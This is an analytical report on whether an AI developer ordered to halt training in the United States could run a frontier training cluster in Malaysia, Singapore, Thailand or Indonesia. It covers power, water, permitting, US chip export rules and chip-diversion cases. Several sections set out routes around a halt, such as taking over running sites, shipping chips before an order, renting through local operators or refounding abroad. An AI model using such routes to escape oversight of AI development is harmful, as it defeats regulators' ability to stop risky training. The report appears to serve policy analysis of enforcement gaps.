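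However, the energy research group TransitionZero has found through modelling that the peninsula can meet rising demand through 2029 without major new capacity, although its gas plants might have to run up to 76% more than now. The government is also keeping old thermal plants open for longer. A single cluster would add only 1.1 to 1.4% to peak demand, which the grid could almost certainly carry for 90 days. The authorities might still refuse it, because they would weigh it against all the other data centres that want power.

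They do not seem to know how much power that is. The energy minister told parliament that data centres would use 73,274 gigawatt-hours in 2035, an average of 8,400 MW and 31% of consumption. A forecast from the same ministry in the October economic report puts them at 12,900 MW by 2030. In November the ministry put their share at 21% in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. Some of these figures may measure the most that sites could draw, and others what they will probably use. Forecasts this far apart give officials good reason to be careful with new approvals.

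Malaysia plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, partly to protect supply for households and factories. It should open in 2029 or 2030 (Zulkifli, 2026, *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*), too late for a developer that has to move now.

The project might be able to generate its own electricity, which the energy minister has encouraged data centres to do. In August DayOne and TNB's generation arm agreed to study up to 1,500 MW of on-site generation for a planned campus in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, according to Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*. But if the project chose gas, it would join American and European developers in the queue for turbines. Delays in connecting to the grid have led those developers to plan their own gas plants, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center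 Boom* (2026).

### Water in Johor

Many data centres in Southeast Asia cool their computers by evaporating water in cooling towers, which takes less electricity than air cooling but uses a lot of water. *Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) is the number of litres a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers draw. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power its computers draw. Johor requires a WUE of 1.4 or lower and a PUE of 1.8 or lower. Malaysia's national guideline for WUE is looser, at 2.2.

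In one day the computers in the example cluster would draw 200,000 kilowatts for 24 hours, or 4.8 million kilowatt-hours. At the WUE limit, the site would use:

4.8 million × 1.4 ≈ 6.7 million litres a day

Johor has approved 21.277 million litres of treated water a day for its 19 operating data centres, and the example cluster would need nearly a third of that. EconoTimes describes this figure as both the centres' use and their approved supply. It is more likely the approved supply, since The Vibes reported in November 2025 that actual use in Johor was 9.07 million litres a day, and data centres nationally use about half of the water they have approval for.

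Johor produces 2,034 million litres of treated water a day, so the approvals come to 1.05% of output and the cluster would need 0.33%. The state could physically supply that much, but the operators of the 19 centres asked for 73.088 million litres and got 29%. If the state cut the cluster's request in the same proportion, the project would get just under 2 million litres, which is enough only if its WUE is about 0.4 or lower.

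The existing centres may also need more water than they use now. If all of Johor's 1,110 MW ran at full power and at the WUE limit, the sites would need 37 million litres a day. To stay within 21.277 million litres of treated water a day, they would need an average WUE of 0.8 or another water source. By November 2025 the state had also approved more than 30 projects that were not yet operating, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, so a newcomer would come after them.

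Johor is in a drought. Water levels in six of its dams are falling, and the El Niño behind the drought should peak in March. Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state's infrastructure chief, told lawmakers in November that data centres were not to blame for the falling levels, because all 19 get their water from two treatment plants on the Johor River and none from the six dams. They therefore all depend on the same river. In November 2025 pollution in the river disrupted the supply to almost 800,000 people, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*.

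Adding treated water will take years. Johor plans to raise its capacity to over 3,000 million litres a day by 2030, but a new reservoir can take up to eight years to build, and S&P expects treated water to remain scarce until the late 2020s. The federal government has told the states to be careful in the meantime. Investment minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in October that state governments sometimes get excited and promise data centres everything, but "don't calculate how much water is actually available" (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

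A project with enough money can avoid much of this. Bridge Data Centres is building a plant in Johor to clean municipal wastewater for cooling, and AirTrunk is developing a recycled-water scheme with a state-owned company. The Chinese operator ZDATA says its Johor site uses only treated wastewater, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Japan's NTT plans to circulate its cooling water in a closed loop. But a water-saving design may need more electricity. At Johor's PUE limit of 1.8, the cluster would draw 360 MW in total. Recycling plants also take time to build, so a shortage of treated water would probably delay a new site and raise its cost without ruling it out.

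### The ban on Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres

In November 2025 Johor said it would stop approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres because they could use up to 50 million litres of water a day, as much as 200 times what higher tiers use.

The Uptime Institute, an American advisory organisation, devised the usual tier scale to rate how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails or needs repair, not how much water it uses. A Tier 1 site has one path for power and cooling and no spare equipment. Tier 2 adds some spare parts, such as an extra generator or pump. At Tier 3, staff can take any piece of equipment out of service without switching off the computers, and a Tier 4 site keeps running even if a piece fails unexpectedly. A Tier 1 site with closed-loop cooling can use hardly any water, far less than a Tier 4 site with cooling towers.

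Johor's figures are hard to believe for typical sites. Fifty million litres is more than twice what the state has approved for all its operating data centres. At a WUE of 1.4, it would cool almost 1,500 MW of computers, more than Johor has. One two-hundredth of that, 250,000 litres, would cool only about 7 MW. The official who gave the figures may have compared a huge, inefficient site with a tiny, efficient one. The Business Times gives a more sensible reason for the rule, that lower-tier sites tend to have older cooling systems that use more water.

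The rule would matter to a training project because training does not need a high tier. The software regularly saves a copy of its progress, and after a power cut the run continues from the last copy. A full day of outages would add about 1% to a 90-day run. A bank or a hospital could not accept that much downtime, but a developer in a hurry might do without backup generators and spare cooling to save money and time.

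Johor would refuse such a site even if it used very little water. The project would have to install equipment it hardly needs, and generators and large electrical parts can be slow to arrive. It could still build, but not in the quickest way. The ban covers new approvals, so it would not affect a project that moved into an existing building.

### Local opposition and the preference for AI

In February 2026 residents of Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, protested against a 300 MW data-centre complex that ZDATA was building. Khaleej Times calls the protests the first of their kind in Malaysia. About 20,000 people live nearby. Some complained of dust and coughing, and others of low water pressure. ZDATA said its site had not caused the low pressure. A state assemblyman conceded that data centres should not be too close to homes, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen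 as ‘strategic throttle’*.

The protesters got free car washes, dust barriers and equipment to reduce the noise. They did not stop the project, and the head of the residents' committee told CNA that he supported the data-centre boom because it would bring jobs. Worldwide, 57% of data-centre projects were at least three months late in 2025, and JLL lists residents' objections as one of several causes. A project in Johor could face similar trouble if it built near houses, but few neighbours would notice if it replaced old computers with new ones in a finished building.

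Opposition might become more serious if a drought left homes without water while a data centre kept running. The Business Times quotes the chairman of Malaysia's water regulator as saying he does not want that to happen. In a shortage, a foreign company that had fled its own government would be an easy customer to cut off.

On the other hand, federal policy favours AI work. Anwar said in February that the federal government had been turning away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years. He did not explain how officials identify them, and analysts told CNA that operators could get round the policy by installing a few GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips would pass any such test. The preference would help the project get into the queue, but the project would still need a grid connection, a water allocation and the Task Force's approval.

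Selangor is the most obvious alternative within Malaysia. It has not banned any category of data centre, but it checks projects against international efficiency standards and requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. A developer that wanted to bring its own American equipment and start within months would struggle to meet the local content requirement.

### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

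**Singapore** rations data-centre capacity by deciding which companies may add it. This would stop a new cluster outright, however much its operator offered to pay. The standard for an efficient site there is a PUE of 1.25, at which the example cluster would need 250 MW in total. Water is less of a problem, because AirTrunk, Keppel and Singtel's Nxera cool their sites with NEWater, the city-state's reclaimed water. Singapore is also working with Malaysia and Vietnam on a plan to import renewable electricity from Vietnam, but that will not help a project that needs power now.

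**Thailand** is likely to be easier. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Khaleej Times in July that investors were becoming more interested in Thailand as Malaysia tightened its scrutiny. Thailand's grid serves a peak of more than 30,000 MW, so 300 MW would be a smaller share of demand there than in Peninsular Malaysia. The 859 MW of data centres under construction will need roughly 1,000 to 1,300 MW with cooling. The project would have to compete with them for connections, but the country as a whole has enough capacity for another data centre.

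Thailand gets much of its electricity from gas, which is currently a weakness. The Straits Times reports that the Iran war is restricting imports of liquefied natural gas and that gas-fired generation is falling across the region. Malaysia is an exception because it has its own gas.

Water could become a problem on Thailand's eastern seaboard, where developers are building large campuses among refineries and petrochemical plants. The area ran seriously short of water in the 2005 drought. At Johor's WUE limit, the 859 MW under construction in Thailand would use about 29 million litres a day at full power, more than Johor has approved for all its operating centres. The eastern seaboard would supply only part of that, because the sites are spread over more than one region. Around Bangkok, finding a large enough site with a strong grid connection is probably harder than securing water.

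**Indonesia** has two very different locations. Greater Jakarta is on the Java–Bali grid, the country's largest, where 300 MW would be a small addition. The city is short of clean water and is sinking, partly because people and companies pump so much groundwater. A data centre there would do well to use recycled water or closed-loop cooling. Neither problem seems likely to stop a well-funded project, but a new grid connection and building would take time.

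Batam's limits are much tighter. The island has its own small power system and depends on rain-fed reservoirs. Oracle's 72 MW site would use about 2.4 million litres of water a day at Johor's WUE limit, and the example cluster would need almost three times as much water and power. The island would probably need new power stations before it could supply the cluster.

### What a project could avoid by taking over a site

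Most of these limits take effect when a developer seeks approval to build or expand. A project that moved into a running data centre in Johor would inherit the centre's electricity connection, water supply and permits, as long as it stayed within the previous tenant's share.

| Limit | Building a new site in Johor | Taking over a running site |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force and state approval | Could stop the project | Probably not needed if the site does not expand |
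| Grid connection | At least 12 months | Already in place |
| Shortage of new power stations | Could lead to refusal or delay | Little effect, since planners have already counted the site's demand |
| Treated water | Less than requested; recycled water takes time to arrange | The site keeps its allocation |
| Ban on Tier 1 and Tier 2 | Rules out the simplest design | Does not apply |
| Tariffs and shortfall penalties | A small cost | A small cost, probably through the landlord |
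| Local opposition | Delay, especially near homes | Little for neighbours to object to |

The inherited supply might still not suit the project. AI chips draw far more power per rack than ordinary servers do. If a hall was built for CPUs, the project might have to replace the cooling and wiring before installing its chips, and it could fill only as many racks as the hall's supply could power. If the hall already held AI chips that the project could rent, it would need no refit.

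A takeover would also leave TNB in control of the electricity. A 300 MW load is too large to hide from the utility, and diesel generators could not realistically replace the grid for a run of several weeks. The Malaysian government could try to end the run by having the site disconnected, without seizing any chips.

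## How the United States controls the chips

American law would apply to the chips in a cluster in Johor, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can require a licence to ship an advanced American-designed chip or to resell it abroad. Since November 2026 it has also required licences when certain foreign customers use the chips over a network.

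The November rule is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese companies, and it does not address developers fleeing a halt. A developer headquartered in the United States can therefore still send advanced chips to all four countries without a licence. But that developer is also the easiest for an American halt order to reach. If the developer moves its headquarters abroad to escape the order, it loses the exemption.

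### Why American law follows a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover three kinds of movement. An *export* is a shipment out of the United States. A *re-export* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to Malaysia. An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as a sale of servers by one company in Johor to another. Any of these may need a licence, even if no American takes part.

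Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* gives BIS authority over them because it covers foreign-made goods that result directly from American technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American design software or American-designed equipment. Practically every maker of advanced chips uses such software or equipment. A chip stays under BIS's authority even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review (2026).

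These powers cover goods, and a customer who rents computing power receives no goods. BIS took that view in an advisory opinion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that no supplier could legally have sent to China.

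### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, including subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Chinese companies turned to renting chips in data centres that operators in neighbouring countries built to serve them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

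In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. All four countries were in the middle tier, where most buyers in each country would have shared a national allowance of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. That is about a fifth of the computing power in the 200 MW example cluster. The rule also created a control on the weights of some advanced models.

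The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In July Bloomberg reported that officials had drafted a much narrower replacement requiring licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, because they suspected that buyers there were passing chips on to China. BIS did not issue it, and for another 16 months most companies could send chips to both countries without a licence.

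Policy towards China itself loosened in the meantime. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sent to China and Macau. The November rule then restricted the route through Southeast Asia. It covered the two countries named in the 2025 draft and added Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil.

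### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two controls that a halted project might face, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term from an executive order, but it concerns the same chips as before.

**Shipments to five countries.** Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence. BIS chose the five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

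BIS will decide each application on its merits. According to National Law Review, it will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work and how closely that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on its government's cooperation with BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that applications for the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, start with a presumption of approval.

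**The American exemption.** Nobody needs this licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the supplier must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The report covers the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, their performance and the date.

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt but local and other foreign operators need licences. If the same happens across Southeast Asia, more of the region's new chips will belong to companies that the US government can order to cut off a customer.

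**Remote use by restricted companies.** The second control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and two of Thailand's neighbours, Cambodia and Burma, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

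The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, take the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. A current Nvidia chip, at 2,500 trillion operations a second, has a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. The example cluster has 4 billion TPP, more than 300 times the threshold. At the speed per chip assumed for that cluster, 300 chips would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a listed company cannot stay under the threshold and train a frontier model in any useful time.

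BIS adds together data centres that share computing work over a network, so splitting the work between buildings does not avoid the control. The control also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains or supplies models for a company in one of those countries. If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, it needs a licence for the change of use.

An exception covers *commercial recommender systems*, the software that ranks videos for a viewer or products for a shopper. The computing must serve no other purpose, and systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify, according to A&O Shearman. ByteDance might therefore keep some of its TikTok computing in Johor without a licence, but it could not train a large language model under this exception.

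**Checks on customers.** A supplier must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These checks are meant to find Chinese owners, but they would also make it hard for a halted developer to rent a large cluster anonymously.

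The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Straits Times mistakenly reported that it would take effect 90 days after publication. The public may comment until 19 January, but companies must comply in the meantime, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

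The 90 days are a transition period for data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to listed companies. BIS has not defined "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue supplying those companies, and otherwise risk restrictions on future chips. A separate 30-day period, which ends on 19 December, covers chips that were already on their way when BIS published the rule.

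### The argument over past rentals

BIS also says some of the renting was illegal all along. Its 2023 control covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now reads those words to include chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the only remote user or takes more than half of the computing power. In advice quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says companies that understood the rule differently should report themselves.

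Few in the industry seem to have read it that way. The Straits Times wrote that such rentals were not illegal until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's account of the earlier law contestable. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also lobbied for a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control remote use.

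An operator in Johor with large Chinese customers now has to worry about penalties for contracts it signed years ago. That may make it more cautious about a tenant that has defied a US government order. It may also go to court, and if BIS lost, any later attempt to use the same powers against a halted project would be weaker.

### Four projects under the rule

The rule would treat a project differently depending on its nationality and whether it needs new chips. The table shows how the rule applies as it stands in December 2026, without any change Washington might make in response to a project fleeing.

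| Project | Bringing in new American chips | Using chips already in the country |
|---|---|---|
| US company with its headquarters still in the US | No licence, but monthly reports | No licence |
| The same company, re-founded in the host country | Licence, decided case by case | No licence to rent; a licence to buy |
| Local operator that rents to either company | Licence, decided case by case | No licence |
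| Project with a Chinese parent | Licence, usually refused | Licence above 12 million TPP |

**The American company** is exempt because its headquarters are in the United States, whatever it does with the chips. If the Commerce Secretary issued a halt under the FRONTIER Act and the company then ordered 100,000 chips for a data centre in Johor, its supplier would still not need a licence under the November rule. But the halt would make the training itself illegal, and the supplier would risk breaking the order if it knowingly helped.

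BIS would also learn about the shipment. If the chips left on the first day of a month, the supplier could wait about four weeks to report them, but a large project could not install them and finish a training run in that time. The developer would do better to have its chips in place before any halt, when the reports would look routine.

**The re-founded company** would need a licence for every new chip. The Commerce Secretary, whose department had ordered the halt, would decide the application, and approval is hard to imagine. Selling the old company's servers in Malaysia to the new one would be an in-country transfer, which would also need a licence. The founders might try to avoid a sale by keeping the servers in the same Malaysian subsidiary and changing only its parent. They could then argue that the user had not changed, but BIS has read its rules broadly before and would probably reject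 the argument.

The company could still rent computing power. Wiley's lawyers think the November rule narrows BIS's old position on rented computing but leaves it in place for customers with no tie to a listed country. On that reading, a Malaysian firm founded by American engineers who had defied a halt could rent the entire example cluster from a local operator, and neither would need a licence. The halt order might still make the deal illegal under American law.

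The local operator would take most of the risk in such a deal. It would need licences for its next chips, and BIS could refuse them because of the tenant. BIS could also put the operator on its Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed in November, which would largely cut it off from American technology. An operator that planned to buy no more American chips would have less to fear, but few companies build data centres with that plan.

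**The Chinese-owned project** is the rule's main target and has the worst prospects. Some projects with American founders could fall into the same group. BIS wants suppliers to consider who controls a developer as well as who owns it, so one that fled abroad and got most of its money from a Chinese investor might count as Chinese. A developer that paid for its computing by training models for a Chinese company would face the same restriction, whoever owned it.

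The rule could make it easier for the other three to find chips. Data centres that fail to get a licence for their Chinese customers by 17 February will have to drop those customers or risk losing access to new chips. If the operator owns the chips, it may then rent them to somebody else. If it sells them instead, a buyer from the host country needs a licence, but an American buyer does not. Until BIS changed the rule, an American developer under a halt would be among the few who could take over those chips without asking BIS first.

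Nobody knows yet how many chips this will free. BIS may grant licences, some customers will qualify for the recommender exception, and much of ByteDance's space in Johor reportedly holds CPUs.

### How fast Washington could withdraw the exemption

The November rule took full effect three days after its release. US law lets BIS issue export rules without first inviting comments, and BIS could use the same procedure to remove the exemption for any company under a halt. The change might need only a sentence, and it could be in force within a week of officials agreeing on it.

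Agreement within the administration could take longer. In May 2025 it promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and it did so 18 months later. President Trump acknowledged in November that his Treasury and Commerce secretaries held opposing views on China, according to The Straits Times. Unusually, BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. But much of the delay came from disagreement over relations with China, and an administration that had just ordered an American company to stop training would have fewer reasons to let it import chips into another country.

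The president may limit the exemption before any halt. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that he has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, needed a licence with immediate effect. Under the November rule, BIS may send similar letters about shipments that might end up serving listed companies. It would need other legal grounds for a letter about an American company's own cluster in Malaysia.

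Suppliers can withhold chips without a government order. Nvidia has reportedly paused shipments, and an exemption doesn't help a buyer while a supplier's pause lasts.

Any of these steps would come soon enough to stop a developer that began shipping chips after a halt, because 100,000 chips take months to deliver and install, but too late to stop one whose cluster was already running. The rental gap would be harder to close than the exemption. To stop a re-founded company from renting, BIS would have to extend its remote-use control to customers with no Chinese connection, and WilmerHale already doubts whether Congress gave BIS authority over remote computing.

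### Control over the model itself

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of models that had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. A related foreign direct product rule would have extended this requirement to some weights produced abroad on advanced chips. If both rules had been in force, a halted developer would have needed permission to send its half-trained model to Johor, and BIS could have claimed authority over the finished model as well.

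The November rule repealed both provisions, according to Holland & Knight. BIS had never enforced them, so the repeal did not change what companies can do in practice. But the government has given up an existing legal basis for stopping the transfer. It would have to rely on the halt order or write a new control, and it could not recall weights that had already left.

In June 2026 the US government also issued a directive on Anthropic's models, which suggests that it could act on a named developer's models rather than on chips. Such an order could take effect without any shipment or licence application, but it would still work best on a company with staff and money in the United States.

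### What happens to chips that are already installed

If a project had chips running in Malaysia and the United States then banned all further supply, the chips would keep running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products contain no kill switch, and software already on the machines would still work without updates. The project would have to manage with the spare parts and expertise it had.

Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models suggests how many replacement parts a large run needs. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. If the example cluster failed at the same rate per chip, a 90-day run would have about 4,300 interruptions, or one every half hour. Around 2,200 would come from the GPUs or their memory.

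Even if each of those 2,200 faults destroyed a chip, the project would lose 2.2% of its chips. A developer could buy that many spares in advance or finish on a slightly smaller cluster. It would also need spare cables, power supplies and network equipment, but these are easier to get than chips. Newer chips sit in denser, liquid-cooled racks and may fail more or less often than Meta's did.

Losing outside engineers would probably hurt the project more. If the cluster failed every half hour and took five minutes to restart, the project would lose a sixth of its computing time. A developer experienced with large clusters would have the software and staff to recover faster. A new company with a borrowed cluster would want help from Nvidia and the server maker, which would have to refuse if American law forbade it.

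A ban on parts and support would therefore do little to stop a single run of a few months. It would matter more to a company that wanted to stay in business, because at Meta's failure rate the cluster would lose about 9% of its chips in a year, and it would fall further behind each time Nvidia released a faster chip.

BIS can also act against the people who keep the machines running. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, service, finance or resell a controlled item that they know has been part of an export violation. If a project got its chips through an unlicensed transfer, the rule would apply to its landlord, its bank and the technicians who replaced its parts. A Malaysian company with no American business might ignore the rule, but a bank that handles dollars could not. The rule would be of little use against a project that rented legally imported chips, since there would be no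 export violation.

### Whether Huawei could replace American chips

A project that could not get Nvidia chips might turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The main problem would be getting enough chips. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, could reportedly get only 16,000 of the 200,000 Huawei 950 chips it needed. A foreign newcomer would be unlikely to do better unless Beijing wanted it to.

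Huawei announced in 2025 that each 950 would perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a fifth of the speed of a current Nvidia chip. Matching the example cluster would take about 500,000 of them. If the chips run half as fast at 16 bits and reach 40% of their maximum, DeepSeek's 16,000 would manage:

16,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days

That is a quarter of the amount at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. The chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶, and matching the example cluster's 90-day run would take about 31 times as many. The chips could still be useful for running a finished model or for smaller experiments.

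An American developer switching to Huawei's system would also have to adapt its software, because most Western laboratories write their training code for Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips. Moving a large training run could take experienced engineers months. The developer could move a half-trained model too, but would have to check that it kept learning properly on the new hardware.

Huawei's chips do not clearly escape American law either. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910 series was probably made with American technology without the necessary licence, so companies using those chips might be violating General Prohibition 10, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The same reasoning could apply to the 950. The threat would do little to deter founders who had already defied a halt, but a Malaysian landlord with Nvidia chips in another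 building would have to take it seriously.

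## What the chip-diversion cases show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have still used such chips in Southeast Asia, and middlemen there have allegedly sent some on to China. None of these companies was fleeing a halt, but their cases are the best evidence of how much the host governments know about the data centres in their countries and how they respond to US complaints.

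Moving a restricted chip into China without a licence is an illegal re-export. Renting the same chip to a Chinese company in a Malaysian data centre was probably lawful until November 2026, though BIS now disputes that for some past rentals. A halted project would not need to send chips to China, so the rental cases are closer to its situation.

The evidence ranges from a White House official's post on X to criminal charges and a manufacturer's shipping records. No court has yet convicted anyone in the Singapore cases.

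### The server-fraud charges in Singapore

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. They arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them the next day. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

The case centres on three companies known as the Aperia Group and three of their senior officers. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the officers falsely told the server makers Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out these charges and similar ones against a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, and the man who controlled it. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years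 in prison. The police have also frozen a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Aperia's chief executive bought partly with the proceeds.

Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the most recent charges, from 12 November 2026, involve 917 servers, worth over US$100 million in total, that two other companies acquired from Aperia International. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. If each server held eight GPUs, a common design, there would be about 7,300 chips. But roughly $109,000 a server is a low price for eight top-end chips, so the real number may well be smaller.

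The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know whether they had gone any further, because "we have no visibility beyond our borders", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The charges concern false statements made from Singapore, so a conviction would not establish that any chip reached China. *Nvidia chips case*, in The Straits Times, reports that Aperia's chief executive and the three companies are contesting all the charges against them.

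Shanmugam said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government. The raids came about 15 months after the first alleged false statement and four weeks after a Bloomberg report on DeepSeek. Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025) recounts that report, which said American officials were examining whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through Singapore. The tip-off alone may explain the raids, but the police already had good reason to take it seriously.

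### Why Singapore had 22% of Nvidia's sales and 1% of the chips

A lot of American suspicion of Singapore came from Nvidia's results in late 2024, which attributed 22% of its quarterly revenue to Singapore, more than to any country except the United States. But a minister told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*.

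Both figures can be right because Nvidia counted sales by billing address. A multinational can buy servers through its Singapore office and have the manufacturer ship them straight to Texas. Nvidia told reporters that many customers used their Singapore entities to buy products destined for the United States and the West.

Nvidia later began sorting its revenue by where each customer is headquartered. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98% of sales in its 2026 financial year, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Singapore's share was therefore no more than 2%.

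The gap between sales and use could include smuggling but does not by itself indicate it. Chen reports in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Nvidia's sales through Singapore were worth $10.2 billion in the quarter to July 2025. Chen also cites reports that at least $7.5 billion of chips reached China through companies connected with one businesswoman, Alice Huang. Even if that allegation is true and Nvidia billed all those chips to Singapore, the $7.5 billion would be less than its sales there in that single quarter.

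Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore's government tracks the use of chips that arrive in the country and knows exactly how local data centres deploy them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A halted project would therefore be hard to hide inside Singapore. A Singapore company that rented or bought computers in Malaysia would attract less attention, because the chips would not have to enter Singapore.

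### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Alice Huang used to run, is the largest case. It began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, making it the biggest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024.

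American investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies this and says it complies with American export controls. The alleged $7.5 billion is well above the company's known imports, so the estimate must include chips that came through other companies or were left out of the import figure. Nobody has publicly established how much of Megaspeed's hardware left Southeast Asia.

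The United States opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 but learned of the American interest only when BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed that June.

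Singapore's police questioned Huang on the day of the inspection and kept her passport. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence of an offence relating to Megaspeed's suspected false declarations about servers. They gave her a stern warning for misleading them about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left the same day. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it started, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

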